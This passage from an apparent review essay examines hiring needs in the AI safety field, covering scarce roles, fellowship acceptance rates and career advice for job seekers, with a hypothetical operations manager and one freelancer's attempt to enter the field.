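The sample is also narrow. *Coverage roster* (2026) shows that three organisations, Goodfire, the Center for AI Safety and Apollo Research, supplied 51 of the 69 roles, while Redwood Research and GovAI supplied none. Only 11 roles stated a minimum number of years of experience. Their median was four, which fits Barnes's claim that ten years aren't necessary, though the sample is tiny.

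Interviews with employers suggest they care more about independence than years of experience. BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that organisations want people who can lead work on their own, and that either years of professional experience or a few impressive projects can show this. BlueDot runs courses for newcomers, so it benefits from telling them the field is open. But Coefficient Giving has hired people without long experience. One of its staff wrote in the discussion under *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that generalist grantmaking jobs often suit people straight out of university, and named four colleagues who had done well in them. More senior jobs, and specialist ones such as China expert, generally require several years of experience.

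Barnes is probably right that most jobs don't need ten years of experience. But the newsletter's claim that people often just need initiative and a willingness to learn is too optimistic, at least for technical research. The employers MATS interviewed mostly wanted experienced researchers who could contribute immediately. They also expected to need fewer junior people for routine technical work within two to five years, because AI can do more of that work and senior engineers are better at spotting AI's mistakes. AI has since progressed faster than Barnes expected, so this change may come sooner. Some of the answers from 2025 may already be out of date.

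### Senior researchers, operations leaders and grantmakers

Zurek's review includes some of the people Barnes lists as scarce, namely chiefs of staff and, more tentatively, people with policy experience. It also lists senior researchers, research managers, other operations leaders and grantmakers.

The evidence for a shortage of senior researchers is fairly good, because MATS heard about it from many kinds of employer. The ability they found hardest to develop was research taste, which means picking promising questions and setting priorities without constant guidance. At the time, employers mostly wanted people who could run experiments quickly within an existing line of research, but most of the technical organisations expected people who invent new lines of research to become more valuable within two years. Research managers seem especially hard to find, even though, as Zurek points out,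 a good one doesn't have to be a great researcher.

Zurek's evidence on operations leaders comes from unpublished data and five interviews with senior operations staff. Employers usually want someone who is both experienced and committed to the mission, but mostly find committed juniors or experienced people who don't share their concerns. *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* (2026) describes much the same problem, based on seven interviews and one written response from senior staff in the field. Several participants thought a capable senior professional could learn enough about AI safety in weeks, while professional judgement takes years to develop. A commenter who had run a small AI safety group doubted this and suspected that people who say it have low standards.

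The leader of one small, established research organisation told the interviewers that this problem wasn't among their main challenges, because a referral had recently solved their latest operations difficulty. The project contacted about 20 organisations and heard back from 12, and those with hiring problems may have been keener to talk.

Which roles seem hard to fill also depends on where employers look. Zurek wrote that almost no pools of experienced fieldbuilders (people who recruit, train and connect others in a field) exist outside the AI safety community. A commenter found this astounding and pointed to the environmental, labour and civil rights movements, where tens of thousands of people do similar work. Zurek agreed that these people exist but said employers have no obvious way to find them. The commenter's argument is stronger, because although fieldbuilders with AI safety context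 are rare, employers willing to teach that context would have far more people to choose from.

Zurek cites an estimate that 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants, together distributing hundreds of millions of dollars a year. If the total were $300 million, each would be responsible for an average of $5 million to $10 million. In 2026 Coefficient Giving had around $1 billion to allocate across AI safety and catastrophic biological risks. It was hiring more than ten grantmakers and senior generalists that year and called itself "acutely capacity-constrained". Few organisations employ grantmakers, so a survey of leaders across the field would hardly show the shortage, even if each empty post delayed millions of dollars in grants. This may be why grantmakers aren't on Barnes's list.

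This shortage looks easier to fix than the others because Coefficient Giving is willing to hire new graduates, but the same staff member added that it can hire only a limited number before it needs more experienced managers. Zurek found no solid evidence of a shortage of founders.

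## What Barnes advises job seekers to do

Much of Barnes's practical advice is second-hand. In the 2025 survey newsletter, they passed on what 38 leaders of AI safety organisations said about courses, skills and getting noticed. Barnes's own advice comes mostly from Forum replies to people looking for work or choosing a career. It covers learning to code, looking beyond EA organisations, and earning to give (taking a well-paid job to donate much of the income). Barnes doesn't organise this advice into a plan, but most applicants would need to start by learning about the field.

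### Gain context

Respondents named six programmes or providers more than once as good preparation for a job. 80,000 Hours listed them in this order:

1. BlueDot courses
2. the Talos Fellowship, for careers in European AI policy
3. MATS
4. fellowships at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI)
5. the ERA:AI Fellowship in Cambridge
6. the Pivotal Research Fellowship in London

The order presumably reflects how often people mentioned each one, though Barnes gives no counts. It's a poor guide to what would suit a particular person. Talos came second, but it would probably be of little help to someone who wants to work on American policy or run an office.

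Employers do reject capable people who don't know the field. Aaron Gertler, a writer at 80,000 Hours who has worked on seven hiring rounds, says in the organization's *How to become a better applicant in one week* that the most common criticism in colleagues' notes on candidates was "seems sharp, but isn't familiar with AI safety".

A course may supply the missing context, but Barnes's respondents said that aspiring technical researchers usually need some research to show as well. Fellowships are the usual way to produce it. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, MATS reports that 80% of its pre-2025 participants went on to work in the field, but MATS selects promising people, so some of them would probably have found such work anyway.

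### The odds of getting a fellowship

Most people who apply for a fellowship won't get one. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) reports 2,203 applications and 126 offers for summer 2026. That is about 6%, which makes MATS somewhat less selective than the many research programmes that take under 3%. *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open (deadline May 3)*, by Pivotal staff Häberli, Tilman and colleagues (2026), puts Pivotal's own rate at about 3% and the rate at similar programmes at 1–5%. The only figure for Talos comes from a former fellow, Mason-Williams (2025), who recalls "thousands" of applicants for 20 places in *My Experience as a Talos Fellow*.

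| Fellowship | Round | Applicants | Places or offers | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | Summer 2026 | 2,203 | 126 | 5.7% |
| Pivotal | Typical round | Not given | About 25 | About 3% |
| Talos | Spring 2025 | "Thousands" | 20 | 1% or less |

These averages are misleading for anyone who isn't a researcher. MATS had a language model score the applications for its largest track, empirical research. Research skills counted for 50% of the total, technical execution for 35% and soft skills for 15%. MATS also cut the research score by 40% if an applicant's experience was far from the projects they wanted to join. An excellent organiser with no research or coding experience could do well only on soft skills.

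A few programmes now cater for people from other backgrounds. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track* lasts three months and is open to people from operations, events, communications, fundraising and programme management. MATS (2026) added a track for founders and fieldbuilders that autumn, with a stipend of $5,000 a month plus housing and meals.

Applying can still be worthwhile with a 3% chance of acceptance, because the first stage is short. Pivotal's main form takes most people under an hour, and each mentor's section takes another 15 to 30 minutes. If an application takes an hour and a half, applicants collectively spend about 50 hours on forms for each place, which provides nine funded weeks with a mentor. Someone who applied to five such programmes, with an independent 3% chance at each, would have about a 14% chance of getting at least one place, which is too low to make waiting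 for a fellowship a good plan.

### Build a skill

Several respondents recommended start-ups as places to gain operations or engineering experience and get used to moving fast. Barnes doesn't give their reasons, but many AI safety employers are also small and need people who can do several jobs. In 80,000 Hours' guide *High-impact roles hire differently. Here’s what you need to know*, Gertler mentions lawyers who ran conferences and accountants who met applicants at job fairs.

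Barnes considers one to three years plenty for policy, and that time can include reading a lot, building relationships, understanding legislation, contributing to public consultations and doing legal work. Some of this doesn't require a policy job. For example, governments often ask the public to comment on proposed rules, and a good response can also be used as a writing sample.

Barnes became a software engineer without a university degree, and still thinks learning to code is a quick way to develop useful skills. But they hesitate to recommend software engineering as "the safe and well-paying career it once was". This caution seems justified, because AI can now do much of the work companies used to give junior programmers. Coding is probably a better choice as an addition to another skill, such as policy analysis or running an organisation's internal systems, than as a career for someone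 who mainly wants security.

### Publish work and meet people

The respondents strongly emphasised working in public. They suggested sharing projects, writing posts and comments, making videos, and building useful things with AI. Employers need to know that an applicant can do the work and is "proactive, energetic, and reasonable", and public work gives them some evidence before they spend time on an interview.

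Applicants often hear a narrower version of this advice, to write about AI safety. Emily Marais, a freelance web designer trying to enter the field, heard it repeatedly, but in *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, Marais (2026) doubted that writing was a good use of time for an operations specialist. Ben West, who was trying to hire generalists, agreed. West suggested that applicants instead clearly demonstrate success at the work they want to be hired for, which usually doesn't involve writing. Recruiting may be an exception, because it's hard to show someone a well-run hiring round except by describing it.

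West's version is better advice for most people, and it fits what Barnes's respondents said, since they also mentioned projects and tools. Gertler remembers an applicant called Joy who, when asked an open question about improving a website, sent more than a dozen good corrections to its main pages, and whose résumé no longer mattered after that.

Barnes also tells job seekers to attend events and get to know people, especially in Washington DC and at organisations that host events, and recommends EA Global, a series of effective altruism conferences, as another way to meet employers. The newsletter doesn't explain why Washington matters so much, but Zurek's review suggests two reasons. People who work on US policy will probably have to live or spend a lot of time there, and much of the job is building relationships with people who disagree with each other.

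Meeting people can also lead to referrals. Barnes recommended a talk on job hunting by a colleague, Laura González Salmerón, to Siobhan Ball. González Salmerón called it pure luck when an organisation contacts you because someone there happens to remember you. Ball disagreed, telling Barnes that a good reputation in such a small community is mostly earned. Ball has a point about people already in the community, but an equally capable outsider has no reputation there, which is a good reason to go to events before applying.

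### If no offer comes

Barnes first suggests looking beyond EA organisations, and reminded Nick that jobs there are very competitive. In another reply, Barnes offered questions for someone whose situation they knew nothing about: could the person work on important policy in government, build career capital at a start-up, or fill a niche they're suited to, perhaps with a co-founder?

The first two are good questions for almost anyone, although citizenship rules and security clearance requirements will exclude some people from government jobs. Founding an organisation is a much riskier fallback. Funders and incubators (programmes that help people start organisations) usually want founders who already have some credibility, and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes that people mostly gain it through the same selective research programmes. Someone employers keep rejecting for lack of context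 will probably have the same trouble with funders. Founding makes more sense for an experienced person who has seen a specific gap and already knows who would use the result.

Barnes's other suggestion is to earn to give, which they call "a really strong option" and the best one for many people. Someone who can't get a job in the field can still give money, although donations seem less useful than work if, as Barnes believes, the world's biggest problems are talent-constrained.

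There's also a case for small donors within AI safety. Zurek estimates that Coefficient Giving supplies well over half of the field's philanthropic money. Constraints on its public position keep it from funding some broad groups of projects, so other donors can support good projects in those groups.

Ula Zarosa went further than Barnes in the February 2026 discussion. Zarosa said most people should earn to give because there aren't enough jobs, and those who can handle the stress of starting projects should create their own. Zarosa also wanted donors to have local groups where they would feel needed. The job seeker with small children already donated, but had the impression from online discussions that a modest earner's money hardly counts. Barnes's comments don't cover how much someone needs to earn or where they should give, so they don't help much with that worry.

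### An invented example

Sam, a hypothetical operations manager, has six years' experience at a logistics company and no background in AI. Sam starts by taking a BlueDot course in the evenings. The course might not help Sam get a job if Sam finishes it unconvinced that AI is a serious danger, because many employers want people who share their concern. Sam also applies for five fellowships and probably gets none.

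Sam doesn't need to join a start-up, since six years is well above the one to three that respondents mentioned. The harder part is proving what Sam did in those years. An employer would learn almost nothing from "managed suppliers" but would find "reduced late deliveries by a third" useful. If the company never measured the result, or won't let Sam share it, Sam needs other evidence.

Sam publishes a set of templates that a ten-person nonprofit could use to run a hiring round. Perhaps nobody in AI safety reads them, so Sam sends them to a few heads of operations and meets two of these managers at a conference. Both are encouraging, but neither has a vacancy or knows Sam's work well enough to recommend Sam. A small paid project would give one of them that knowledge, if they have the budget and the time to supervise it.

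Sam then applies for ten operations jobs and reaches the last stage twice, losing both times to someone who already works in the field. Sam could now look for an operations job in a government body that deals with AI, or stay in logistics and donate part of the salary. Both options are still open because Sam kept the old job. Someone who had resigned to take the course might have had to accept the first offer from any employer.

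### Marais's six months

Marais had a somewhat similar experience. Marais decided to move into AI safety in late 2025 and had calls with two career advice services, which told Marais that the field needed their skills and encouraged them to volunteer and take a course. Marais then ran user research and led the redesign of an events page for AISafety.com, a directory of the field, and rebranded and rebuilt a second organisation's website. They also read newsletters and attended local events and a London conference. By June 2026 Marais had some promising leads but no confirmed paid work.

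Marais had done most of what Barnes's respondents recommend and had work to show for it, which is evidence against the idea that initiative is often enough. It's only one case, though, and Marais wanted freelance contracts, which may be harder to find than jobs. They also took BlueDot's short course near the end of the six months, whereas Barnes's advice would suggest taking it near the start.

Marais, who had treated their paid work like a side project for six months, complained mainly that the move takes too much effort and that few people will get as far. Karen Maria Alston, who had taken a similar route, asked whether the field was selecting people who can manage a long period of uncertainty over those who could contribute most. Another commenter thought that if organisations were desperate for generalists, nobody would have to work unpaid for months to get a job, and that organisations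 should at least say they need highly skilled generalists.

A third commenter, Mark Aiken, proposed that organisations offer more short paid assignments, such as improving a recruitment process or writing a communications strategy. The organisation would get some useful work without making a long-term commitment, and the worker would get a reference and some context. This seems better than more volunteering, because people with rent or childcare to pay could do it too.

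### What Barnes's colleagues add

Barnes mostly advises people on what to do before they apply, while Gertler's two guides cover the application itself. In one recent round, just under 800 people applied, and Gertler read half of the applications, spending less than five minutes on each. The team had to reject more than 90% before the work test, a sample task that resembles the job. Gertler mostly said yes to people with a strong referral or something memorable in their application, which helps explain why Barnes's respondents care about public work and events.

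Gertler also suggests volunteering, but on a smaller scale than Marais did. Gertler once drove cars, ordered food and picked up rubbish at an EA event, and its leaders referred Gertler to another organisation that needed help. The two events took less than two weeks of work, and the second organisation later hired Gertler. Working briefly alongside people who hire may help a job seeker more than months of work on a website, even if the website is more impressive.

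Barnes's newsletter doesn't cover work tests, which nearly all of these employers use. Gertler tells applicants to follow the instructions exactly, explain their reasoning, keep about ten minutes of a long test to check their work, and not submit barely edited AI text. They should also admit what they don't know, because many of these employers distrust applicants who oversell themselves. A late-stage rejection can still be useful. Coefficient Giving turned Gertler down in 2018 but referred them to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which gave them a job.

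Matt Beard, an adviser at 80,000 Hours, suggests dividing applications into about 25% for dream jobs, 50% for the applicant's main target, and the rest for safer jobs that build skills outside AI safety. Barnes also recommends jobs that build skills, but in the Forum reply, the advice is for someone who is already struggling to find work. Beard's approach is safer because applicants try for these jobs from the start instead of waiting until other applications fail.

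Beard also thinks efficient, driven people from many backgrounds can move into AI safety within three months. Gertler took 18 months to get a first job at an EA organisation, and six months weren't enough for Marais. Anyone who depends on a salary should budget for much longer than three months, or keep their current job while they try.
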